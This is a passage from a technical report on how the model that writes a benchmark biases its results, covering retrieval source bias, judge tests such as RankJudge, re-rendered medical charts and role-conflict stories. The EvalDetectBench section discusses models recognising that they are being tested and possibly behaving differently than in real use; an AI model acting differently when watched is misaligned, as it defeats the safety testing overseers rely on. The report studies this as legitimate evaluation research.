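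Huang and colleagues argue that retrievers learn a shortcut. Passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text tends to have the same features, so a retriever that learns to score them highly will also favor machine-written text. But the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 0.1 percent of the variation, so perplexity is at best a small part of what the retrievers learned.

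Two experiments support the shortcut explanation. During training, a retriever learns to score relevant passages above others, called negatives. In one experiment, the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to different queries, so both groups had similar surface features and the retriever could gain little from the shortcut. On a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five results) to +1 (only human text), the average preference was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under standard training. The less biased retriever was also less accurate.

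The other experiment changed retrievers that had already finished training. The researchers averaged the difference between the numbers for machine passages and their human counterparts, which gave a direction *n* of length 1. They then removed that direction from each passage's list of numbers *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*

Across five datasets, this reduced ANCE's bias to 10 percent of its original level and the bias of four other retrievers to between 48 and 67 percent. It also worked on most texts from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, although the team had calculated the direction from Llama 2's rewrites.

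### When source bias changes a benchmark

Source bias matters most when human and machine documents compete in one collection. When Dai and colleagues tested the human and machine-rewritten versions in separate collections, the neural retrievers' scores for the first result differed by less than 4 points, and neither version consistently scored higher. Contriever scored 54.0 on the human abstracts and 55.7 on the rewritten ones, while TAS-B scored 52.7 and 50.7.

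A collection in which machines wrote every document therefore avoids the most direct form of the problem, though Bommarito warns that source bias may still affect SHELF's rankings by an unknown amount. The TREC 2023 passages date from 2021 or earlier, so modern language models probably wrote few of them.

The danger is greater when a designer adds machine-written documents to a human collection. A retriever with strong source bias will rank these documents too high, so it will lose points if they are wrong answers meant to mislead the search and gain points if they are the correct answers. Either way, the benchmark's ranking of retrievers would partly reflect how strongly each one favors machine-written text.

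## A test of AI judges written first by GPT-5.5 and then by Claude Opus 4.7

van Elburg and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4o gained from having written their questions, because no other model wrote a version for comparison. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, did make such a comparison. They had GPT-5.5 write a test of judges, then had Claude Opus 4.7 write another by the same recipe. This is a source swap, and it shows the same model both as the author of a test and as an ordinary participant.

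### What a judge has to find

RankJudge shows a judge two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound. In the other, one of the assistant's replies contains a planted flaw of one of seven types:

- contradicting an earlier reply
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
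- inventing an answer that the document does not contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- answering an ambiguous question without asking what it means
- refusing a question that the document answers

The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. In one pair, the user asks whether some variables in a machine-learning method are learned, and the assistant replies that it cannot fully determine this from the paper, although the paper gives the answer. The judge gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and the right turn but called the refusal an evasion, so it got no credit.

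### How the instructions fix the answer key

The pipeline picks a flaw type and a style of user behaviour at random, and the source model writes the two conversations in separate requests. In the sound conversation, the assistant faces a situation where the flaw could occur and handles it well. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user still asks something the document does not cover, but the assistant admits that it does not know. For the flawed conversation, the source model plans turn by turn, chooses a turn for the flaw and records its number, so the complete answer exists before any judge sees the pair.

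In *Silencer*, the source model had to solve its own questions and could put a wrong solution in the answer key. In this test it doesn't have to solve anything, but the key records what it was told to write, and it may have written something else. The key is wrong if a planted evasion reads more like a refusal, or if the conversation meant to be sound contains an accidental mistake.

GPT-5.5 also checked the published pairs and could see the intended answers. It rejected incoherent plans, conversations that strayed from their plans, and pairs containing claims, outside the flawed turn, that the document did not support. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Disorganised replies were the hardest flaw to introduce. Of the 174 pairs meant to contain one, 130 failed for not following the plan, usually because the reply was still clear.

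Tang and colleagues dropped another 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, since these cannot distinguish between the judges. They read 120 of the remaining 703 and rejected 17, including 11 where the flaw was a failure to ask for clarification. Most of the rejected pairs were among the hardest, so they also removed the hardest 5 percent, which left 652.

### How the judges are ranked

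The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each judgement as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if its three-part answer is right, and the pair wins if it is not. Each side has a strength *θ*, and

probability that judge *j* is right about pair *q* = *θ*ⱼ / (*θ*ⱼ + *θ*_q)

The fit finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely and converts them to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

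Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ *θ*

This is the Rasch model from *MathDuels* on a different scale. On the published test, GPT-5.5 is rated 1867 and Opus 4.7 is rated 1510. The median pair with a missed clarification is rated 1525, so the Rasch model predicts that GPT-5.5 would get a pair with that rating right 88 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 would 48 percent.

If every judge has seen every pair, ranking by Elo gives the same order as ranking by number of right answers. The ratings depend on which judges and pairs enter the fit, so a rating of 1700 on one test need not be equivalent to 1700 on another. The project page for Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge* describes Elo as meaningful only as a ranking, and the *RankJudge* source swap compares ranks.

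### What changed when Opus 4.7 wrote the test

The second test used the same source documents, prompts, checks and 21 judges. To save money, Tang and colleagues generated only 50 pairs for each of the three subjects.

| | GPT-5.5 as writer | Opus 4.7 as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 1,200 | 150 |
| Pairs that passed the checks | 821 | 131 |
| Pairs used in the ranking | 652 | 107 |
| Rank of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
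| Rank of GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Rank of Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did much better on the test it wrote. The two tests' rankings of all 21 judges had a Spearman correlation (which compares the judges' rank numbers) of 0.917 and a Kendall's τ of 0.810. Without the two writers, these rose to 0.979 and 0.906.

Tang and colleagues had a reason to remove GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that did not depend on the results. This matters because removing the two judges that moved furthest would raise the correlation in any experiment. The reversals are also heavily concentrated on these two judges. The 21 judges form 210 pairs, and a τ of 0.810 means that 20 pairs changed order. GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 is in 12 of those 20, although only 39 of the 210 pairs include either model. Among the other 19 judges, 8 of 171 pairs changed order.

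These 19 judges also make it possible to estimate each writer's advantage separately, which was impossible in the earlier example with only two models. GPT-5.5's rank against the 19 reflects its ability on both tests, plus any advantage from authorship on the test it wrote. The same is true of Opus 4.7. When the writer changed from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second to sixth and Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to third, each ranked only against the 19.

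This reasoning assumes that neither model's test is unusually hard for the other model in particular. A test by a third writer would help check this assumption.

### Whether chance could explain the change

Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the changes in rank, and 107 pairs is a small test. The judges ranked third to ninth on the published test are within 93 Elo points of one another, so a moderate change in rating can move a judge several places.

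The published ratings have 95 percent margins of error of 65 points for GPT-5.5 and 43 for Opus 4.7. With 107 pairs instead of 652, these would grow about two and a half times, to 160 and 106. The margin for a change between the two tests would then be about 173 points for GPT-5.5 and 114 for Opus 4.7. If the other judges kept their published ratings, GPT-5.5 must have lost at least 172 points to fall to seventh, and Opus 4.7 must have gained at least 203 to reach third. By this rough estimate, chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.7's rise but could just about explain GPT-5.5's fall.

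The results for separate subjects make chance a less likely explanation for both models' results. Each subject has between 194 and 240 published pairs. GPT-5.5 ranked second in all three, while Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh in two and joint twelfth in finance. Both models moved several places when the writer changed, but no more than a place or so when the documents changed.

### Other differences between the two tests

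Nobody audited the second test, and Tang and colleagues did not remove its hardest pairs, which are the most likely to have wrong labels. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had people with graduate training in machine learning review a sample of items from *Tampered ML*, another test with planted flaws. The reviewers accepted 93 percent of the items that three strong models all got right, but only 66 percent of those that all three got wrong.

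Wrong labels could favour the model that wrote the test if it repeats the misreading that caused them, so some of Opus 4.7's rise might come from pairs that an audit would have removed. The effect is probably small, because the ranking hardly changed when Tang and colleagues put the removed pairs back into GPT-5.5's test. The Spearman correlation was at least 0.997, and the same ten judges stayed at the top.

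A more important uncertainty is which model checked the second test. GPT-5.5 checked the first, and the description of the swap mentions only a change of writer, which suggests that GPT-5.5 checked both. If so, GPT-5.5 had already accepted the answer to every pair in Opus 4.7's test, which should have helped it as a judge. GPT-5.5's fall would then understate the advantage of writing the test. If Opus 4.7 checked the second test, the swap changed both the writer and the checker, and some of the effect could come from selecting the pairs rather than writing them.

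The checks also accepted more of Opus 4.7's pairs (87 percent) than GPT-5.5's (68 percent). Opus 4.7 may have followed the instructions better, or its smaller sample may have included fewer flaws that are hard to plant. A different mix of flaws could shift the ranking, but only if it affected the two writers far more than the other 19 judges.

### Why writing the test might help

Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preferential bias, but it differs from the usual kind, in which a judge favors its own text. The same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so favoring its own text would not help a judge identify the flawed one.

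A model may instead recognise a flaw that it would have written itself. If GPT-5.5 has a habitual way of writing evasive replies, that could help it notice them as a judge. But it does not always notice them. GPT-5.5 planted an evasion in one of a pair of conversations about Monsanto's annual report, then preferred the flawed conversation when judging the pair. Thirteen of the 21 judges got the whole answer right, including gpt-oss-20b, which ranks last overall.

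The writer and the judge may also interpret the flaw categories the same way. Every judge receives the writer's definitions word for word, but some cases are still borderline. For example, a vague reply that hedges on an answerable question could be an evasion or an unnecessary refusal. A judge that classifies such cases as the writer did will match the answer key more often. Scoring judges only on which conversation and turn they choose would remove this advantage. On the published test, that change left the ranking of the judges much the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. Scoring both tests this way would show whether GPT-5.5 still falls and Opus 4.7 still rises.

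Familiar style is another possible cause, since it might make a small lapse in a long conversation easier to notice. Having another model reword the conversations without changing the flaws would test this.

The source swap changes all of these things at once, so it measures only their combined effect. *Tampered ML* suggests a way to isolate the planted flaw. Each of its 1,858 items pairs a description of a published experiment with a copy containing one methodological flaw, and the median edit changes 2 percent of the text. Swapping only the model that plants the flaw would leave the style almost unchanged. Ebadian and colleagues leave open whether models judge their own work as reliably as the work of others.

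### When the writer has a disadvantage

An earlier test that also switched source models had the opposite result. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Judges then saw pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. They saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if they contradicted themselves. Repeating the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 270 pairs, compared with 350 from GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

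| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Each model outscored the other on the pairs the other had written. The two-author equations give an average authorship effect of −8.4 points and a difference in ability of less than 1 point. Tan and colleagues expected this penalty, because a model that cannot answer a question consistently will probably struggle to recognise the right answer. They found that the relative performance of judges that had written neither set was similar on both.

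The result probably differs from RankJudge's because the errors have different origins. GPT-4o's wrong answers were real mistakes, which it might make again as a judge. GPT-5.5 planted its flaws by following a definition that it received again when judging. A designer therefore cannot assume that authorship always raises a judge's score, even across benchmarks that share the task of finding the worse of two texts.

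### Which parts of the ranking to trust

GPT-5.5's second place on the published test is doubtful, because it fell to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place is more secure, because it led GPT-5.5 by 92 points on GPT-5.5's own test and stayed first on Claude Opus 4.7's.

Opus 4.7's eleventh place on GPT-5.5's test cannot be due to its own authorship, but Tang and colleagues' explanation for it needs another look. They were surprised that it ranked below Sonnet 4.6, also from Anthropic, which came fifth. They tried four new prompts, but none raised its accuracy to Sonnet's, and they concluded that Opus 4.7 commits to answers after too little thought. Yet it came third on the test it wrote itself. It may need less thought to find flaws of the kind it writes, or GPT-5.5's pairs may exaggerate its weakness. The four prompts cannot settle the question because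 they were tested only on GPT-5.5's pairs.

The published ranking is usable for the other 19 judges, which moved by at most about one place on average between the two tests. A correlation of 0.979 is still compatible with one judge having moved by up to four places, and judges ranked close together had overlapping margins of error even before the swap.

Other benchmarks may not be as stable. *EpiQAL* (2026) tests models with questions about epidemiology papers. A Qwen model wrote all three parts of the benchmark, and in a source swap, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote new questions from 50 articles for each part. Among the evaluated models from neither writer's family, the rank correlations between the old and new versions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00. The 0.76 could reflect the small sample of articles or a real effect of the writer on models unrelated to it.

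## The same content rewritten by another model

When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of RankJudge, both the planted flaws and the wording changed. In re-rendering, another model rewrites a benchmark's text but keeps the facts and correct answers fixed. If one model's score then shifts relative to the others, the writing is the likely cause. A 2026 study did this with medical records. Two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, did something similar, but their new versions also changed some of the content.

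### One set of patients, two writers

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) describes a benchmark of fictional hospital patients built from medical exam questions, each about one case. Kimi 2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, listed the diagnoses and findings in each case. A program matched these to standard medical codes and grouped compatible cases into 1,268 patients, each with two to eight hospital visits. Kimi then wrote a background for each patient, put the visits in order and revised the later notes to mention earlier illnesses.

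One patient, a 58-year-old man, arrives with a burst appendix, returns eight months later in a diabetic crisis, and eight months after that is in intensive care with respiratory failure. The correct list of diagnoses contains those three illnesses, however the chart words them. The evaluated models had four main tasks:

- listing the patient's diagnoses
- summarising the chart, which means mentioning up to 20 key findings
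- retrieving the parts of the chart that are evidence for the diagnoses
- working out what question a doctor wanted a scan to answer

The retrieval score is the share of a model's first five choices that are relevant. The other tasks use versions of F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's answers that are right and *R* is the share of the right answers that the model found. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

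Kimi 2.5 Thinking, which worded the charts, was also one of the ten evaluated models. It came first on diagnosis, scoring 0.732 to GPT 5.3's 0.703, and second overall. To check whether its own writing had helped it, Park and colleagues had GPT 5.3 write new narratives and backgrounds for 100 patients. They then tested both writers on the two versions, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5, which had written neither.

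The comparison is paired, so each model is tested on the same patients in both versions, and the analysis averages each patient's change in score. Suppose a model scores 0.90 and 0.88 on the two versions of an easy patient, and 0.40 and 0.37 on those of a hard patient. The patients differ by about 0.5, but the changes are only −0.02 and −0.03. Comparing two separate groups of patients could easily miss a change that small.

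The table shows each model's score on GPT 5.3's version minus its score on Kimi's.

| Evaluated model | Diagnosis | Summary | Retrieval | Scan question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 Thinking | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT 5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |

### How to show that a difference is negligible

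An ordinary significance test can provide evidence that two scores differ. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, because a small enough test will not detect any difference.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin *ε*, the smallest difference that would matter, which Park and colleagues set at 0.05. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST, tries to reject two claims: that the true difference is *ε* or more, and that it is −*ε* or less. If it rejects both at the 5 percent level, the two versions count as equivalent. For a measured average difference *D* in a large sample, this amounts to

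|*D*| + 1.645 × SE < *ε*,

where SE, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3. With 100 patients, the standard error is 0.03, and 1.645 × 0.03 is 0.049, so the versions would pass only if the measured difference were almost zero. The study would need about 310 patients for the versions to have an 80 percent chance of passing when there is truly no difference.

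A difference can also be statistically significant and still negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models' scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models showed statistically significant differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

How useful the result is depends on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. In *Synthetic Hospital*, the margin of 0.05 is wider than Kimi's lead of 0.029 on diagnosis, so two versions could pass the test and still put different models first.

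Park and colleagues report the measured differences and which were significant, but give no *p*-values or intervals from the equivalence tests. The summary scores changed by at most 0.027, which suggests the new wording had little effect on them. But each figure in the table is based on only 48 to 135 items, so these small changes do not establish equivalence. On retrieval, all four changes are larger than 0.05, so no model can have passed the equivalence test.

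### An uneven drop in retrieval scores

Park and colleagues conclude that GPT 5.3's rewriting made retrieval uniformly harder, but they did not test whether the drop was uniform. They compared each model's loss with zero rather than with the other models' losses. The losses ranged from 0.058 for GLM 5 to 0.144 for GPT 5.3, though chance might explain much of that variation. Only Opus 4.6's loss of 0.087 was significant after a correction for testing many differences. GPT 5.3's loss was larger but not significant, so its estimate is probably noisier.

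The ranking also changed. For four models without ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 − Σ*d*²/10, where *d* is the number of places each model moved. The correlation was 0.80 on each of the other three tasks, so one pair of neighbours swapped places on each. On retrieval it was −0.40, so one model must have moved from first place to last or from last to first. The four models had scored close together on the full public test, between 0.798 and 0.833, so a small change could reorder them. Still, the study's claim that the ranking stayed essentially the same does not hold for retrieval.

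An uneven drop is evidence of source-model bias only if it favours the writers. Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 wrote neither version, so their average change is an estimate of how much easier or harder GPT 5.3's version was. On summaries, for example, they gained 0.015 on average while Kimi lost 0.004, so Kimi did 0.019 better on its own text than on GPT 5.3's, relative to them. The same calculation for both writers gives:

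| Task | Kimi's advantage on its own text | GPT 5.3's advantage on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −0.034 | −0.001 |
| Summary | +0.019 | −0.018 |
| Retrieval | +0.002 | −0.072 |
| Scan question | +0.002 | +0.019 |

Neither writer benefited consistently from its own wording. Kimi did relatively worse on its own text in diagnosis, the task it led, and GPT 5.3 did much worse on its own text in retrieval. With so few items, though, the experiment could easily miss an advantage of two or three hundredths.

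### Kimi's part in the answer key

Re-rendering can detect only an advantage that comes from the text. Kimi also helped set the answers, which were the same in both versions. It labeled which findings in each exam question were key, and a summary has to mention those. It also rated how strongly each finding pointed to a diagnosis, and those ratings help determine which parts of a chart count as evidence.

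Kimi also suggested a code for each diagnosis, and the program accepted the 83 percent that were valid billing codes. This check catches invented codes but not real codes for the wrong illness. If Kimi makes the same mistake when it takes the test, its wrong answer is scored as correct. Such cases may be rare, because scoring uses only the first three characters of a code, but Kimi's lead on diagnosis is small enough that a few could affect it.

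The experiment may also have changed too little text to reveal much about style. Most of each chart is copied from the exam questions. In 4,211 of the 5,602 visit notes, Kimi had reworded the history of the present illness, with instructions to keep every clinical detail and add no more than two sentences about the past. A benchmark with documents written entirely by a model could show a larger effect.

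In another way, the experiment changed too much. The writer makes up the chronic conditions and home medicines in the patient backgrounds, so some of these may have differed between the two versions.

Having Kimi rewrite its own charts would have been a useful control, because any rewording can move scores a little. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social-bias tests, measured this "noise floor" by translating test items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, which barely changed their meaning. If a second version by Kimi had also lowered retrieval scores by 0.06 or more, the drop would probably have had little to do with GPT 5.3's style.

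### Dilemmas that change in the telling

A short story leaves a writer more room to invent than a medical chart does. *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on first-person stories in which two roles clash, such as father and judge. GPT-4.1 listed duties for each role and described three situations for each duty, ranging from routine to critical. It then combined two situations from different roles into a story of 100 to 200 words. After each of the 13,914 stories, the evaluated model chooses which role should come first.

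Under the scoring rule, a model should choose a role every time if its situation is the more urgent one, half the time if the two are equally urgent, and never if it is the less urgent one. For each case, the score averages the squared difference between the expected and actual rates over all pairs of roles, then adds the three averages and multiplies by 100. A perfect model scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores 100 × (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²) = 50. A model that always ranks the roles in the same order, regardless of urgency, scores 125. All ten evaluated models scored between 72 and 86, worse than chance, because they often favoured the same roles regardless of urgency.

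Shin and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version of the benchmark and tested four models on both. Lower scores are better.

| Evaluated model | GPT-4.1's version | Gemini 2.5 Flash's version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

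The ranking was the same on both versions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first. Shin and colleagues take this as clear evidence that there is no self-preference, reasoning that a biased benchmark would have put GPT-4.1 ahead on its own stories. But GPT-4.1 could have had an advantage on its own stories and still come second, if Flash was better by more than that advantage.

The gaps between the models suggest that authorship did matter. Flash leads GPT-4.1 by 1.20 points on GPT-4.1's version and by 7.24 on its own version. The two-author equations from the start of the report give a true lead of 4.22 points and an average authorship advantage of 3.02.

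The two smaller models wrote neither version, and both scored about 1 point higher on Flash's version, so it was probably a little easier. Relative to them, Flash gained 4.7 points from its own version and GPT-4.1 gained 1.3. Shin and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and GPT-4.1's gain could well be noise. Flash's gain is larger than any gap between adjacent models in the ranking of all ten.

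Wording is probably not the only cause, because the model writing the stories also invents details. In one of GPT-4.1's stories, a courier must choose between delivering a parcel and watching an online forum for election candidates. In the instructions, the delivery had the lowest urgency, since the parcel was slightly late but would still arrive that day, and the forum had a higher urgency because it was streaming at that moment. GPT-4.1 turned the parcel into medication that a customer expects before nightfall. A reader could reasonably put the delivery first, but the answer key still favours the forum.

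Human checks would not have caught this, because the three people who did them read the short descriptions rather than the finished stories. They compared the urgency of 300 pairs of situations, and their majority view matched the labels 98 percent of the time.

Such details might also explain part of Flash's gain. A model that adds details by its own criteria for urgency may apply the same criteria when it answers. Shin and colleagues do not say whether Flash reused GPT-4.1's situations or wrote new ones. If it wrote new ones, the experiment was a source swap and provides little evidence about the effect of wording alone.

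### Conversations that look like tests

Style can also affect a safety measurement without helping the model that wrote the text. Developers test models for harmful behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. The team, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. A judge model answered several questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test.

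In one experiment, six models supplied conversations based on real coding sessions, and all six judged how much each conversation seemed like a test. Conversations with Claude Opus averaged 0.410, those with GPT models 0.527, and those with Gemini models 0.603. Every judge found the conversations with Opus 4.5 the least like a test. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in scores. When the judges replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones, it still accounted for between 8.4 and 11.3 percent.

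People may bring different kinds of work to different models, so Li and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the replies or from the users' requests. They cut each conversation to the user's first message and one reply. In one condition, they kept the original model's reply. In the other, the judge wrote its own reply and then assessed the result.

| Model in the original conversation | Score with judge's reply | Score with original reply | Difference |
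|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.488 | 0.569 | +0.082 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.434 | 0.679 | +0.245 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.390 | 0.698 | +0.308 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.406 | 0.702 | +0.296 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.407 | 0.710 | +0.304 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.406 | 0.717 | +0.311 |

Li and colleagues treat the last column as the contribution of each model's style, which they put at +0.09 for Claude and +0.31 for GPT. The source of the conversation accounted for 2.8 percent of the variance with the original replies and 1.0 percent with the judge's replies, a fall of 63 percent. Of all the models' conversations, Claude's looked the least like tests with its own replies and the most like tests without them, so users' requests cannot explain why they had seemed so natural.

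The individual contributions are harder to interpret, because the condition without the original reply still contains a reply written by the judge. The +0.31 is therefore the difference between GPT's reply and the judge's, not the effect of adding GPT's style to a neutral text. All six differences are positive, and they average 0.26. This may be because judges find their own replies more natural, or because the original replies contain traces of the coding tools the models were using. The replies also differ in content, which could explain some of the effect. The contrast between Claude and the other models is better evidence of a style effect, because the same judges assessed them all.

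This is different from a model scoring higher on a test it wrote. In the experiment with full conversations, judges scored conversations from their own model family slightly lower on average (0.498) than those from other families (0.521). Source-model bias would appear as an interaction between the source and the judge, which accounted for only 3.2 percent of the variance.

The source model can still change how well a judge appears to recognise tests. A judge does well when it scores real conversations lower than tests. If most of the real conversations come from a model whose replies look like part of a test, the two groups become harder to separate, which may lower some judges' measured performance more than others'.

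Li and colleagues recommend taking the real conversations from the judge's own model family. That suits this measurement, because a model in real use sees its own replies, but it would be a poor rule for testing ability. When such conversations are not available, they partly adjust the scores for differences between source families. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judges' ranking and the own-family ranking from 0.83 to 0.89.

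### When wording matters little

Wording seems to matter least when the answer key is independent of the writer and the task depends on facts. In *Silencer*, where people had supplied both the mathematics problems and the key, a model's relative score rose by only about 0.02 when the problems were in its own wording. *Synthetic Hospital* only partly meets the first condition, but its diagnoses and summaries depend on facts that both versions of a chart contain, and none of the eight scores for those tasks changed by more than 0.027.

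A fixed answer key does not by itself prevent wording from affecting scores. The retrieval task in *Synthetic Hospital* had a fixed key, but models had to decide which passages were most relevant, and new wording lowered their scores by as much as 0.144. In the role conflicts, the key was fixed before GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, but the right choice depended on how urgent each situation sounded.

A designer can check for this before testing any models by asking whether a careful reader would have to give the same answer to both versions. A burst appendix is the same diagnosis in any style, but the courier's choice may depend on whether the writer put medication in the parcel.

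## Relatives of the source model: shared training data and writing style

Benchmark designers sometimes leave the source model out of the ranking, or have an older model write the test and rank only newer ones. Either precaution works only if no other model shares the source model's advantage. The source model's relatives may share it, because they learned from much of the same material.

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and some are built from the same base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Models from different companies can also be related through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A model trained this way may pick up some of the other's phrasing and mistakes, even if the names don't show that the two are related.

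### How a relative could gain

The argument that writing style helps relatives has four steps:

1. Each model writes in a recognisable style.
2. Training on a model's text, or on similar text, makes that style more probable to another model.
3. A model handles more probable text better, so it answers more questions correctly.
4. The source model's relatives therefore gain more from its wording than other models do.

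There is good evidence that individual models have recognisable styles. GPT-4 could usually pick out its own news summaries, and the translation study found distinctive habits in each model's Bemba. It is less clear whether models in the same family write alike. In *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 wrote opening exchanges that looked about equally like tests, but exchanges written by two Gemini models looked like tests to about the same degree.

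Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to each next token in the training text, which lowers the text's perplexity. It should also slightly lower the perplexity of similar passages.

The weakest step is the claim that more probable text leads to more correct answers. *Silencer* came closest to testing this claim and found that a model gained little from rewording human-written questions. On a test with an average score of 60, the gain would be about 1.2 points in mathematics and 0.4 on knowledge questions. A relative whose style is only partly similar to the source model's should gain less. Perplexity also explained little of why some search systems prefer machine-written documents.

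Relatives can gain even when style gives them no advantage, because they tend to make the same mistakes as the source model. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, and the source model repeats 8 of them, a relative 5 and an unrelated model 3. The relative then gets 2 more undeserved points than the unrelated model. Wrong labels caused far more of the bias in *Silencer* than wording did, so shared mistakes are probably the larger part of a relative's advantage whenever a model wrote the answer key.

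### What a small Qwen model learned from its relatives

Some of the clearest evidence that ancestry matters comes from training rather than testing. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on text that four models generated without a prompt: Qwen2.5-0.5B itself, the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the more capable Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B. The student model made 40 passes through about 5 million tokens of this text.

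The student improved most when trained on its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B and then Qwen3-8B. Llama's text helped least and often lowered the student's scores, especially in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Ordinary text from a public collection did not produce the gains in reasoning and code either.

Qwen3-8B has the same developer as the student and does better on standard tests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the developer trained it differently. A shared developer is therefore only a rough guide to how closely two models are related.

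Alemohammad and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. It did no better than when trained on its own text, and it did worse on two tests of common sense and science, so Qwen's text was not simply better than Llama's.

They also examined whether text helped the student because the student already assigned it a high probability. At lower temperatures, the student gave its own text a higher probability than Llama's. At 1.25, the temperature used in the main comparison, this advantage disappeared. The average of −ln *p* per token was 9.10 for the student's own text and 9.01 for Llama's (perplexities of about 9,000 and 8,200). Only the student's own text improved its reasoning, even though Llama's was slightly more probable.

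Average perplexity therefore did not measure whatever made the text useful. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that a relative's text contains longer patterns that fit what the student has already learned, though they did not measure this directly. They compared perplexity only for the student's own text and Llama's, so the comparison cannot explain why Qwen2.5-7B's text was more useful than Qwen3-8B's.

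The experiment measured how much a model learns from text, whereas a benchmark measures how well it answers questions. A model may understand a question and learn nothing from it. The text was also unlike any benchmark, because its perplexity was in the thousands, which suggests that much of it was incoherent. The result makes it plausible that models learn more from text written by related models, but it is not evidence that they score higher on benchmarks those models wrote.

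### Training on material that resembles the test

Developers also use strong models to write practice problems for weaker ones. If the same strong model later writes a benchmark in the same format, the weaker models have in effect been trained for it. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*. They use the term benchmaxxing for training on data that resemble a benchmark but contain none of its questions.

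Their Inflation Score compares accuracy on the benchmark, *B*, with accuracy on other questions that require the same abilities, *H*. In simplified form,

Inflation Score = (*B* − *H*, with the extra data) − (*B* − *H*, without it).

Suppose a model scores 50 on both sets before the extra training, then 70 on the benchmark and 58 on the other questions afterwards. It gained 20 points on the benchmark, but only 8 of them carried over to new questions, so its Inflation Score is 12.

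Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on material resembling the benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test questions. They then rewrote GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as *Factory-GSM*, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. A problem about sharing apples might become one about machine parts. Models trained on the lookalike problems did much worse on the rewritten ones, which suggests they had learned shortcuts tied to the original wording and settings. An audit of 46 publicly available models found similar patterns.

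This is the best evidence that familiar material can greatly raise scores without any leaked questions. But the extra data were concentrated around one benchmark, so a relative trained on a broad mixture of the source model's text would presumably gain much less.

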